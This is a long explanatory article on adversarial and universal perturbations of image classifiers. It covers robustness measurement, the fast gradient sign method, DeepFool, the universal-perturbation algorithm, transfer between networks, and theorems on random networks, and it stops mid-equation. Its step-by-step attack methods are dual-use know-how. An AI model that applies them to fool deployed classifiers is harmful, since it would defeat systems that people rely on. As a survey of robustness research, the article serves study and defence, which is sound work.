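# Adversarial and universal perturbations of deep networks, and how adversarial training and noise-based smoothing have fared against them

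## What an adversarial perturbation is and how robustness is measured

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a neural network produce a wrong output. The best-studied case is the image classifier, a network that names the object in a photograph. Anyone who can compute how the classifier's output depends on each pixel can usually find a change too faint for a person to notice that turns a correct output into a wrong one, often with high reported confidence. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example, and first described the effect in deep networks in 2013. Later attacks defeated most of the defences proposed since then. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) lists three kinds of defence that have held up: training the network on perturbed images, taking a vote over its outputs on many noisy copies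 of the input, and formal verification, which analyses the network to prove that no change within a set limit can alter its output. Exact proofs take too much computation for large networks.

NIST also records the same weakness in networks that process speech, video, text and malware. Nearly all the measurements still come from images, partly because pixel values, unlike words, can be changed by tiny amounts.

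### From pixels to a reported confidence

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. In CIFAR-10, the small dataset on which researchers compare most defences, each image has 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. The files store each as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide by 255 to get values from 0 to 1. Krizhevsky's page for *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists 60,000 images, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, in ten classes that do not overlap: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck.

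ImageNet is the larger and more realistic test. The version in common use comes from a yearly competition described in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). It contains more than a million photographs from Flickr and other search engines, which people sorted by hand into 1,000 categories, with one correct label per photograph. Networks commonly take these pictures at 224 by 224 pixels with three color values per pixel, or 150,528 values in total.

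The network passes the numbers through a stack of layers. In the simplest design, which Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out, each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds constants, and applies a fixed non-linear function, such as replacing every negative number with zero. The last layer gives one raw score per class, called a logit, and the class with the largest logit is the network's answer. A function named softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. If zᵢ is the logit for class i, its probability is

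pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the classes. The results are positive and add up to 1. The network's confidence is normally the largest of them, the convention that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, also follow.

If a network gives three classes logits of 5, 3 and 1, softmax converts them to probabilities, and the network predicts the first class with 87% confidence. If the first logit falls by 1.5 and the second rises by 1.5, the network instead predicts the second class with 72% confidence. Modest shifts in the logits can therefore replace one confident answer with another. Softmax produces numbers in the form of probabilities from any logits, so it takes empirical testing to find out whether answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, a property called calibration.

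The loss used in training measures how wrong the network is on a given image. It is usually minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class, so it is near zero when that probability is close to 1 and large when it is close to 0. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights shows which way to adjust each weight. The loss also depends on the pixels, so it has a gradient with respect to the input too. For a CIFAR-10 image, this gradient has 3,072 numbers, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as one pixel value rises and the others stay fixed.

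In their lecture notes, Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, put training and attack side by side. Write θ for the weights, x for the image, y for its correct label and δ for the change to the image. Then:

- training minimises loss(θ, x, y) by adjusting θ;
- an attack maximises loss(θ, x + δ, y) by adjusting δ, with θ fixed and δ small.

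An attacker uses the same gradient methods as training but applies them to the picture instead of the weights. Mądry and colleagues note that random noise seldom alters the model's answer, while steps along a direction computed from the gradient readily do.

### Norms and budgets

"Small" needs an exact meaning before anyone can measure anything. The usual definition appears in the paper behind the main public benchmark, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021), *RobustBench*. Let f(x) be the list of scores that the network gives to image x. Then δ is a successful adversarial perturbation if

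the largest entry of f(x + δ) belongs to a class other than y, and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here ‖δ‖ is a norm, which measures the size of the whole change, and ε (epsilon) is the budget, the largest size allowed. The pixel values of x + δ must also stay between 0 and 1 for the result to be a valid image.

Two norms dominate the literature. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value:

‖δ‖∞ = max(|δ₁|, |δ₂|, …, |δₙ|)

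The L2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length:

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

An L-infinity budget lets the attacker change every value in the image by a small amount. An L2 budget limits the total size of the change, which the attacker can spread across the image or concentrate in a few places.

The standard L-infinity budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, so each of an image's 3,072 values may change by up to 8 steps in either direction on the 255-step scale, about 3% of its range. If every value moves by the full amount, the L2 length of the change is √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. By comparison, changing a single value from pure black to pure white gives an L2 length of 1. For ImageNet the standard budget is half as large, 4/255 or about 1.6% of the range, but there are 150,528 values to move, so the L2 length can reach about 6.1. Croce and colleagues apply 4/255 to all ImageNet networks, whatever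 their input resolution, because an L-infinity limit applies to each value separately.

Much smaller perturbations can fool some networks. Carlini and Wagner made Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, misclassify images by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a change of one step in 255.

CIFAR-10 also has a standard L2 budget of 0.5. A perturbation of that size spread evenly over the image changes each value by a little over 2/255, much less than the L-infinity budget permits. Concentrated on a single value, it can change that value by half its range, which the L-infinity budget forbids. Neither budget contains the other, so a robustness figure means little without its norm and budget. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, collected 186 defended networks that researchers had scored at these budgets. On CIFAR-10, the 98 networks in the L-infinity group classified an average of 53.44%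 of images correctly under attack, and the 20 in the L2 group averaged 76.36%. The two groups contain different networks, so the difference in budget may not explain the whole gap, but Bunzel regards the L2 budget as the weaker threat.

Researchers chose these budgets to keep the true label the same, so an image of a frog perturbed by 8/255 still shows a frog. But the norms only approximate how people see differences between images. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees changes nearly every value in it, yet the picture looks the same to a person. Stickers on a road sign, which have also fooled classifiers, alter a few regions heavily and fall outside both budgets. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small norm-limited changes necessary but not sufficient, which seems right. Failing within 8/255 is a real defect, but a network that withstands those changes may still fail against other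 kinds.

### What the attacker knows, and how many inputs one change must fool

The budget is one part of the threat model, which is the stated limits on an attacker. The other main part is what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the network, including its architecture and weights, and can therefore compute the gradient with respect to the input exactly. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture without the weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most send inputs and read the outputs. NIST divides black-box attacks by what the network returns. If it returns confidence scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by making small changes to the input and measuring how the scores change. If it returns only the final label, the attacker has to search along the decision boundary, the set of inputs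 at which the label changes. Neither restriction offers much protection, because recent methods typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries.

An attacker without access to the target network's internals can train a substitute network, run a white-box attack on it, and try the resulting images on the target. This can work because perturbations made for one network often work on another, a property called transfer.

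Benchmarks assume the white-box case even though few real attackers hold the weights. This is because a defence that relies on secrecy fails once its details leak or someone builds a good enough substitute model. NIST likewise justifies white-box tests as measuring a system against the worst-case adversary.

An attack can also be targeted, meaning it must produce one particular wrong answer, or untargeted, meaning any wrong answer will do. The number of inputs a perturbation has to work on matters more for what follows. Most attacks compute a new δ for each image. A universal perturbation is a single δ that causes errors when added to most images, including images the attacker has never seen. It is much harder to find, because the same pattern has to work on images as different as frogs and trucks, but once the attacker has it, no further computation is needed.

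The usual score for a universal perturbation is its fooling rate, the share of inputs whose predicted label changes when the perturbation is added. The fooling rate does not depend on the true labels, so subtracting it from 100% does not give an accuracy. For example, if a network already mistakes a cat for a dog and the perturbation changes its prediction to "deer", that image still counts towards the fooling rate.

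### Clean, robust and certified accuracy

Papers on defences report three kinds of accuracy. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after a specified attack. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly with a mathematical guarantee that no perturbation within a stated radius changes the predicted class.

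What one would like to know lies between the last two: the share of images that survive every perturbation within the budget. Computing it exactly is out of reach for networks of useful size. Croce and colleagues point out that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, which means that no known method solves it efficiently in general. Attacks and certificates approach the true figure from opposite sides. When an attack succeeds on an image, the question is closed, because the harmful perturbation is there to inspect. When it fails, either no such perturbation exists or the attack was not good enough to find it. Robust accuracy is therefore only an upper bound on the true figure. Certified accuracy is a lower bound, since an image without a certificate may still be safe. In order:

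certified accuracy ≤ true worst-case accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ clean accuracy

The public leaderboard RobustBench scores defences with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and also records any stronger attack result found later. Three of its CIFAR-10 entries, as of April 2026, show how much scores can differ at the 8/255 budget.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Certified accuracy |
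|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% | none possible |
| Five-layer network, trained for certification | 44.73% | 32.64% | 32.24% |
| WideResNet-94-16, top of the leaderboard | 93.68% | 73.71% | none listed |

The five-layer network's true worst-case accuracy lies between 32.24% and 32.64%, and no future attack can push it below the lower figure. The trade-off is that the network misclassifies more than half of ordinary images. The leading network does far better both on ordinary images and under attack, but its 73.71% accuracy under attack is not guaranteed, because it is only the lowest that attacks have produced so far.

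Croce and colleagues describe a case that shows how loose an upper bound on robust accuracy can be. The designers of one defence had reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%, which AutoAttack lowered to 18.50%. The benchmark's team then noticed that the one black-box attack in the set did much better than the white-box attacks run before it. This was suspicious, because a white-box attacker knows more about the model and should not do worse. When they reran the black-box attack from 30 random starting points instead of one, the figure fell to 7.40%.

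The first row of the table shows a WideResNet-28-10, a common convolutional network, given ordinary training with no defence. It classifies 94.78% of the test images correctly without an attack and 0.0% under attack. Because this upper bound is already zero, a stronger attack could not lower it. For practically every image the network classifies correctly, some change of at most 3% per value makes it wrong. An appendix to *RobustBench* also lists the standard network at 0.00% under the L2 budget of 0.5.

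The zero accuracy is puzzling because the network has clearly learned a good deal about the ten classes. Guessing would score 10%, and the test images were not used in training. Yet the network fails under perturbations small enough that a person would still name the same object. The task itself doesn't make this failure inevitable, since the network at the top of the leaderboard still classifies nearly three quarters of the same images correctly under the best attacks tried on it so far.

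## 2013 to 2015: the discovery and the linear explanation

A tiny change to a photograph does not normally change what it shows, so researchers assumed that a network that did well on unseen images would treat nearly identical images alike. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, tested that assumption. For an image x and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r that makes the network answer l:

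minimise ‖r‖₂, subject to label(x + r) = l and every value of x + r between 0 and 1

Solving this exactly is hard for a deep network, so they minimised a sum instead:

c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l)

The first term keeps the change small, and the second pushes the network's output towards the wrong label. They minimised the sum with L-BFGS, a general-purpose method that takes repeated gradient steps and estimates the curvature from them. They also searched over the constant c for a change just large enough to produce the wrong label.

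They tried this on small networks for MNIST, a dataset of 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits, and on AlexNet, an early deep convolutional network for ImageNet. They also tried it on QuocNet, a network with about a billion parameters trained on roughly 10 million unlabeled YouTube images. The search succeeded on every image they tried. On one MNIST network, a typical change of 0.063 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise about 16 times as large made the digits hard to read, but the network still classified about half of them correctly.

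Earlier in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues had already used gradient attacks in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* to test how easily an adversary could evade support vector machines and neural networks in security applications.

More surprisingly, the perturbations also fooled networks they were not made for. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained a network of the same design on each. Perturbations made for the first network caused errors on 5.9% of test images in the second, against 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. The effect was weak, but these perturbations were only just large enough to fool the first network. When the researchers enlarged them from about 0.06 to 0.1 per pixel, the second network's error rate rose to 43%, while random noise of that size still caused only 2.7%. The enlarged perturbations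 caused a 98% error rate in a network with different layer sizes that was trained on the same half as the first. Evidently, a direction of change that fooled one network could also fool another, even when the two had no training images in common.

Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples are so rare that they almost never turn up in a test set, yet so densely scattered that one lies close to every image, much as a rational number lies close to every real number. They also calculated upper bounds on how much each layer of AlexNet could amplify a change in its input. The bounds for the eight layers range from 2.75 to 11 and multiply to about 790,000. These bounds allow small changes to grow greatly, but the true amplification may be far lower, and a large upper bound does not prove that harmful perturbations exist.

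### Many small changes that add up

If adversarial examples lay in scattered pockets, transfer would be hard to explain, because two separately trained networks would need to have pockets in the same places. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued for a simpler cause, which is that deep networks are too linear. Earlier speculation had blamed their extreme non-linearity.

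Their argument starts with a single linear unit, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If w is the list of weights and δ the perturbation, then

w·(x + δ) = w·x + w·δ

An attacker with an L-infinity budget of ε does best by moving every value the full distance in the direction of its weight's sign, so that δᵢ = ε sign(wᵢ). Every term in w·δ is then positive. With n inputs and an average weight size of m, the output shifts by

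w·δ = ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn

The budget limits each pixel separately, however many there are, while the shift grows with the number of pixels.

A hypothetical linear classifier for CIFAR-10 images has 3,072 weights, each either +0.05 or −0.05. Changing one input value by the standard budget of 8/255 moves the logit by 0.05 × 8/255, or about 0.0016. If all 3,072 changes match the signs of their weights, the logit moves by about 4.8. If the signs are random, most of the changes cancel, and the typical shift is √3,072 × 0.0016, or about 0.09. The two perturbations are equally large under either norm, but the matched one typically moves the logit about 55 times as far.

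In a problem with two classes, a logit z corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−z)) when the other class's logit is fixed at zero. A logit of −2.4 gives 8%, and +2.4 gives 92%. The aligned perturbation is enough to raise the probability from 8% to 92%, while the random one typically leaves it at 8% or 9%.

Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that designers deliberately make deep networks nearly linear because such networks are easier to train. The common ReLU unit, for instance, passes positive numbers through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

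### The fast gradient sign method

If a network is nearly linear around an image, the gradient can stand in for the weights. Write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For a small δ,

loss(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ loss(θ, x, y) + g·δ

The right-hand side has the same form as the linear unit, so the best perturbation within the budget is

δ = ε sign(g)

Goodfellow and colleagues named this the fast gradient sign method. It needs one gradient calculation per image, whereas L-BFGS needs many. They reported how often the method succeeded and how confident the networks were in their wrong answers.

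| Network | Dataset | Budget | Error rate under attack | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier, no hidden layers | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

Maxout units output the largest of several linear functions. These budgets are large. A change of 0.25 on MNIST is easy to see, but Goodfellow and colleagues defended it on the grounds that MNIST pixels are essentially either ink or blank paper, so a person can still read the digits. The CIFAR-10 budget applies to rescaled pixel values, so it is not comparable with 8/255. On ImageNet, they changed a classification with an invisible perturbation of about one step on the 255-step scale.

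The success of such a crude method is evidence that the networks are nearly linear. Further evidence came from moving an image steadily along the attack direction. The logits followed nearly straight segments, and the wrong answers filled a wide, continuous range instead of isolated pockets. Near-linearity also helps explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. If networks trained on the same task learn similar weights, a direction that causes errors in one should cause errors in another. When a maxout network and a linear softmax classifier both misclassified an image made for the maxout network, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time.

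Goodfellow and colleagues found that a strongly non-linear model, the radial basis function network, behaved differently. Its units respond only to inputs near a stored point. It misclassified 55.4% of the attacked MNIST images, but with an average confidence of 1.2%. However, such networks generalise poorly, and attempts to train deeper versions went badly.

### Training on single-step attacks

A cheap attack also made a new defence practical. Szegedy and colleagues had already mixed adversarial examples into training and lowered the ordinary test error of a small MNIST network to under 1.2%, compared with about 1.3% for the best standard technique. But L-BFGS was too slow for this to be used widely. Goodfellow and colleagues instead minimised the average of two losses, one on the clean image and one on its single-step perturbation:

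½ loss(θ, x, y) + ½ loss(θ, x + ε sign(g), y)

They recomputed the perturbations throughout training because the network kept changing. The error rate on single-step attacks fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Adversarial training also reduced a larger maxout network's error rate on ordinary digits from 1.14% to an average of 0.78%. Training on random noise of the same size gave almost no protection, and the error rate under attack remained at 86% to 90%. This is probably because random changes mostly cancel, as in the worked example, and so rarely produce inputs that are difficult for the network.

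The defended network's average confidence on its remaining mistakes was still 81.4%. Perturbations computed on the original, undefended network caused a 19.6% error rate on the defended one, slightly more than the 17.9% from perturbations computed on the defended network itself. A white-box attack should do at least as well as a transferred one, so the single-step attack was probably failing to find some effective perturbations. Attacks that take several gradient steps later defeated networks trained this way.

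### Why linearity alone is not enough

Tanay and Griffin (2016) disputed the linear argument in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. They argued that the shift w·δ grows with the number of pixels, but so does the original output w·x if the weights and pixel values keep the same distributions, and whether the perturbation changes the classification depends on their ratio. To check this, they trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 3s from 7s at 28 by 28 pixels and at 200 by 200. Fooling the classifier on 99% of the digits took about the same change per pixel in both cases, roughly 0.16, although the larger images had about fifty times as many pixels.

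They also built a linear problem with no adversarial examples. The left half of each image was random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learned to ignore the left half and weigh the right half evenly. Changing its answer required turning the black half white or the white half black, which produces a true member of the other class.

Their alternative explanation was that the decision boundary can tilt. Real images occupy a small part of the space of possible pixel values, and in many directions they hardly vary. Suppose two classes have the values −1 and +1 on a coordinate u, and every image in the data has the value 0 on a second coordinate v. The boundary u + kv = 0 separates the classes perfectly for any k. But each image lies only 1/√(1 + k²) from that boundary, so raising k from 0 to 10 cuts the distance from 1 to about 0.1. The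 problem doesn't show up in test accuracy, because v is 0 for every test image too.

The same happens when the images vary slightly along v. Tanay and Griffin worked out a case in which the variance along v is one millionth of that along u. Turning the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the label of only 0.2% of the images, although it brings a typical image about six times closer to the boundary. In their experiments with linear classifiers, weak regularisation (a small penalty on large weights) let the boundary tilt in this way as it overfitted the training data. Stronger regularisation reduced the tilt. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training works by removing the tilt.

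Part of the linear explanation holds despite these objections. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that networks start training with random weights whose size shrinks as 1/√n, which keeps signals at a steady strength from layer to layer. With such weights, the shift εmn grows as √n instead of n, while the original output w·x does not grow, because random weights have no relation to the image. In Tanay and Griffin's digit problem, the output grew along with the shift because the weights formed a smooth picture of an average 3 minus an average 7.

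Trained networks keep some of this starting behaviour. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to as many as 256 pixels a side by copying pixels, which adds no information, and trained a convolutional network at each size. Accuracy on clean images stayed the same, but the sum of the absolute gradient values grew as √n, and vulnerability rose with it. Stronger adversarial training weakened this growth and eventually removed it, but also reduced accuracy somewhat. So having many inputs can make a network easier to attack, but how much easier depends on what training does to the weights.

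The strict form of the linear explanation, that a network is exactly linear around each image, is false. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this directly on ReLU networks, which consist of linear pieces joined together. The path from an image to its fast-gradient-sign version crossed many pieces, typically more than a path in a random direction. Neighbouring pieces can have similar slopes, however, so the network may still be approximately linear, which is enough for the attack to work.

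### Theorems on networks with random weights

Approximate linearity can be proved for untrained networks. The simplest case is again a single linear unit. If w points in a random direction, then w·x is typically about ‖w‖‖x‖/√n, and dividing by ‖w‖ gives the distance from x to the decision boundary, about ‖x‖/√n. For a CIFAR-10 image, that is about 1.8% of ‖x‖.

Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that nearly the same distance suffices for random ReLU networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. They also proved that following the gradient finds the perturbation. The theorem holds for any distribution of inputs, so it applies even to tasks that some other classifier, such as a person, performs robustly. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples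 on random two-layers neural networks*, extended the result to wide networks with two layers. They showed that one step is enough because the gradient hardly changes over distances much shorter than the input's length. They described this as a theoretical confirmation of Goodfellow and colleagues' hypothesis.

In *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021) extended the result to any fixed number of layers. They also found that the effect disappears in random networks with enough layers, because these give nearly the same output for every input. Montanari and Wu (2022) then removed the remaining conditions on width in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*.

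All these theorems concern fully connected networks, but image classifiers have mostly been convolutional, applying the same small set of weights at every position in the image. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) proves that adversarial examples exist for these too, but gives no method for finding them. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, February 2026) shows that a single gradient step flips a two-class network's answer with a probability of at least 95% over the random weights. For typical inputs, the step's length is of the order of ‖x‖/√n, which is essentially the shortest possible.

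The core of the proof is short. Suppose that three things hold for an input x:

- the output at x is at most a in absolute value;
- the gradient at x has a length of at least C;
- within a distance of 2a/C from x, the gradient changes by at most C/3.

The gradient's length then stays at least 2C/3 throughout that region. Following the gradient for a distance of 2a/C changes the output by at least 2a/C × 2C/3 = 4a/3, which is more than a, so the output's sign flips. Daniely and Mehalel show that all three conditions hold with high probability, and that a and C do not depend on the size of the image. With a little more work, they show that a single step can replace the gradual path.

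Their theorem assumes a constant number of layers, a width that does not grow too much from one layer to the next, and a smooth activation function. The smoothness condition excludes ReLU but allows smooth versions of it, and they conjecture that the result extends to ReLU.

A bigger limitation is that nobody deploys a network with random weights. Before training, the output has nothing to do with the classes, so nothing keeps images far from the boundary. Training moves the boundary and makes the weights depend on the data. It can also remove much of the vulnerability, since the most robust networks on public leaderboards also started from random weights. Bartlett and colleagues left open whether trained networks stay nearly linear. Daniely and Schacham found some evidence that trained networks are vulnerable at similar distances. They trained networks of two to eight layers to tell odd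 digits from even ones, and for most images found a perturbation only a few units long, compared with an image length of 28.

In *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) proved that the random initial weights can still matter after training. They assume that all the data lie in a linear subspace, as in the example where v is always zero. Each gradient update to a first-layer neuron's weights is then a combination of training images, so it also lies in the subspace. The part of the weights perpendicular to the subspace therefore keeps its random initial values. This gives the trained network a large gradient in directions where the data never vary, much as boundary tilting would predict. Starting from smaller weights, or penalising large ones, reduces this gradient.

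Real images fit this assumption only roughly. In CIFAR-10, 216 of 3,072 directions account for 95% of the variance, but the images vary slightly in the others, so training can adjust the weights in those directions too. The part of the theorem that guarantees an adversarial example also requires far more unused directions than hidden neurons. By its formula, a network with CIFAR-10's input size could have no more than eight hidden neurons. When the assumption and this requirement both hold, Melamed and colleagues prove that one small perturbation, pointing out of the subspace, changes the answer for many inputs.

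## 2016 to now: universal perturbations

Melamed and colleagues' theorem covers only small networks whose data lie in a subspace, but large image classifiers also have single perturbations that change the predicted class of many inputs. In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues computed such perturbations for six networks trained on ImageNet.

### The algorithm

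The algorithm looks for a vector v within the budget that reaches a target fooling rate. It starts with v = 0 and a sample of images, and proceeds as follows:

1. Take the next image x and check whether v already changes its label. If so, move on to the next image.
2. If not, find the smallest extra change r for which the label of x + v + r differs from the label of x.
3. Add r to v.
4. If v now exceeds the budget, replace it with the nearest vector that does not.
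5. After each pass through the sample, measure the fooling rate. Stop if it has reached the target, and otherwise start another pass.

For step 2, the group already had a method. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, started from a linear classifier with two classes and a score of f(x) = w·x + b, whose sign gives the class. The shortest route from x to the decision boundary runs along w, and the change that gets there is

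r = −f(x)w / ‖w‖²

with a length of |f(x)|/‖w‖. Because a deep network isn't linear, DeepFool substitutes a linear approximation at the current point, takes this step, and repeats the process from the new point until the label changes. With more than two classes, it estimates the distance to the boundary with each of the other classes and steps towards the nearest. On two ImageNet networks, DeepFool's perturbations were 13 and 25 times shorter than those from the fast gradient sign method.

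Step 4 is simple under an L-infinity budget, because the algorithm can cut back each value separately. With a budget of 10, if the pattern has 8 at some position and the update for the next image would add 5, the algorithm stores 10 instead of 13. Under an L2 budget, it shrinks the whole vector to the allowed length. Either operation can undo the pattern's effect on an earlier image, and so can the changes added for later images, so the algorithm needs several passes.

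### Fooling rates and transfer

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed each pattern from 10,000 training images, about ten per class, and tested it on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. On the 0-to-255 pixel scale, their L-infinity budget was 10, which is two and a half times the 4/255 now standard for ImageNet. Their L2 budget was 2,000 on the same scale, about 4% of the L2 length of an average image. A pattern that changes all 150,528 values by 10 would exceed this L2 budget, since its length is about 3,880.

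| Network | Fooling rate, L2 budget | Fooling rate, L-infinity budget | Same L-infinity pattern on the other five networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 85.6% | 93.3% | 39.9% to 74.0% |
| VGG-F | 87.0% | 93.7% | 42.1% to 71.8% |
| VGG-16 | 90.3% | 78.3% | 55.8% to 73.1% |
| VGG-19 | 84.5% | 77.8% | 53.6% to 73.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 82.0% | 78.9% | 39.2% to 46.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 88.5% | 84.0% | 45.5% to 50.5% |

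CaffeNet and VGG-F are eight-layer networks similar to AlexNet, and the other four are deeper. The fooling rates on the 10,000 sample images differ from the validation rates by at most 2.4 percentage points, so the patterns hardly depend on the particular images used to compute them. A pattern computed for GoogLeNet from only 500 images, one for every two classes, still changed the labels of more than 30% of the validation images.

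The last column matters most to an attacker who doesn't know which network a target uses. A pattern computed on VGG-19 changed more than half of the labels on every other network. Patterns from GoogLeNet transferred less well, changing at least 39% of the labels.

A network can have more than one such pattern. Shuffling the order of the sample images produced patterns that look alike but are nearly perpendicular as vectors, with a normalised inner product of at most 0.1.

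These were all digital tests, in which software added the pattern to an image file. The researchers also tried a few mobile phone photographs, but they again added the pattern after taking the picture.

Better optimisation has since raised fooling rates. *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) compared methods at the same L-infinity budget of 10. The best rate was 97.4% on VGG-16, up from 78.3% with the original algorithm, and 90.2% on ResNet-152, up from 84.0%.

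Random noise is far less effective than a universal perturbation. On CaffeNet, a random vector with an L2 length of 2,000 changed 10% of labels, compared with 85% for a universal perturbation of the same length. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also tested a perturbation made for one randomly chosen image, the sum of the perturbations for all the sample images, and the average ImageNet image. At comparable lengths, none of these changed nearly as many labels as the universal perturbation.

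### The geometric account

The comparison with noise helps explain why universal perturbations exist. Suppose the nearest decision boundary lies at a distance D from an image with n input values. A random vector of length L has a component of about L/√n in the direction of the boundary, so noise must be about D√n long to cross it. For most ImageNet images, that comes to about 20,000, ten times the length of the universal pattern. If the boundaries near different images faced in unrelated directions, no single pattern could do much better than noise, so their directions must be related.

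Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the smallest adversarial perturbation for each of many validation images. This vector is perpendicular to the decision boundary, so it gives the boundary's orientation near that image. They scaled these vectors, called normals, to the same length, collected them in a matrix, and computed its singular values, which show how strongly the normals are concentrated in a few directions. For CaffeNet, the singular values fell off quickly, unlike those of random vectors, so a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the input contains most of the normals.

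A random vector of length L within such a subspace should change more labels than ordinary noise of the same length, because it has a larger component along any given direction in the subspace. That component is about L/10 in a subspace of 100 dimensions, compared with L/388 in the full space of 150,528 dimensions. The researchers tested this with a random vector of length 2,000 in the subspace of the 100 leading singular directions, and it changed the labels of nearly 38% of a separate set of images. This supports the account, but is well below the 85% that the algorithm reached. The researchers attributed the gap to the algorithm's search for the best direction within the subspace.

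*Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017), a second paper from largely the same group, gives a further reason. It first assumes that the boundary near each image is flat. Under this assumption, it proves that if the normals lie close to a subspace of m dimensions, some vector v with a length of the order of D√m changes the labels of most images when it is either added or subtracted. For a linear classifier with 1,000 classes, m is at most 999, so √m is at most about 32, much less than 388. But the normals of deep networks spread over more dimensions than there are classes, so the perturbations the theorem gives are fairly long. Another weakness is that v may have to be added to some images and subtracted from others. In a linear classifier with two classes, adding v moves one class towards the boundary and the other away from it, so a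 single pattern can fool only half of the images.

They therefore considered curved boundaries. Suppose that, in a slice through the input space containing an image, the region with the image's label lies inside a disk of radius 50, and the nearest edge is 1 unit away. A move parallel to that edge would never cross a flat boundary, but it leaves the disk after √(50² − 49²), or about 10 units, in either direction. If the boundaries near most images curve inwards along the same few directions, one pattern can push nearly all of those images across. The researchers proved a version of this in which stronger curvature guarantees shorter universal perturbations.

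The theorem also suggests a way to construct universal perturbations, by finding the directions in which the boundary curves most on average and picking a random vector from the subspace they span. On LeNet, a small network for CIFAR-10, the researchers measured the curvature near 100 training images. Random vectors from the resulting subspace changed nearly 85% of labels on unseen images, at one fifth of the length that ordinary noise needs. The original algorithm did about as well but needed at least 2,000 images. Random vectors from the subspace of normals, which ignores curvature, did much worse.

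This conflicts less than it seems to with Goodfellow and colleagues' view that near-linearity causes adversarial examples. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the decision boundary is nearly flat in most directions and strongly curved in only a few. A linear approximation can therefore work well for finding the shortest perturbation for one image, while the curved directions matter for a longer perturbation that has to work on all images. But the fooling-rate experiment used only one small network. For larger networks, the evidence is that slices through the boundary curve inwards along universal perturbations, and there are signs that different networks share some of the curved directions, which would explain why the perturbations transfer between networks.

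### Hidden layers and dominant features

Universal patterns also push most images toward a few labels, which the geometric account doesn't directly explain. For each ImageNet class, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues recorded the label that GoogLeNet most often gave to that class's images after they added the pattern. The classes fell into separate groups, and nearly all the classes in a group shared the same wrong label. The algorithm didn't target these labels. The researchers guessed that these labels occupy large regions of the input space.

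Two later accounts look inside the network instead of at its boundary. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, proposed that a pattern works by disrupting an early layer, and that the damage then spreads to the output. If h(x) is the output of a hidden layer, then for a small v

h(x + v) − h(x) ≈ J(x)v

where J(x) is the Jacobian, a matrix that holds the rate at which each output of the layer changes with each input value. They looked for the v that causes the largest total change over a small batch of images:

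maximise Σⱼ (‖J(xⱼ)v‖_q)^q, subject to ‖v‖∞ = ε

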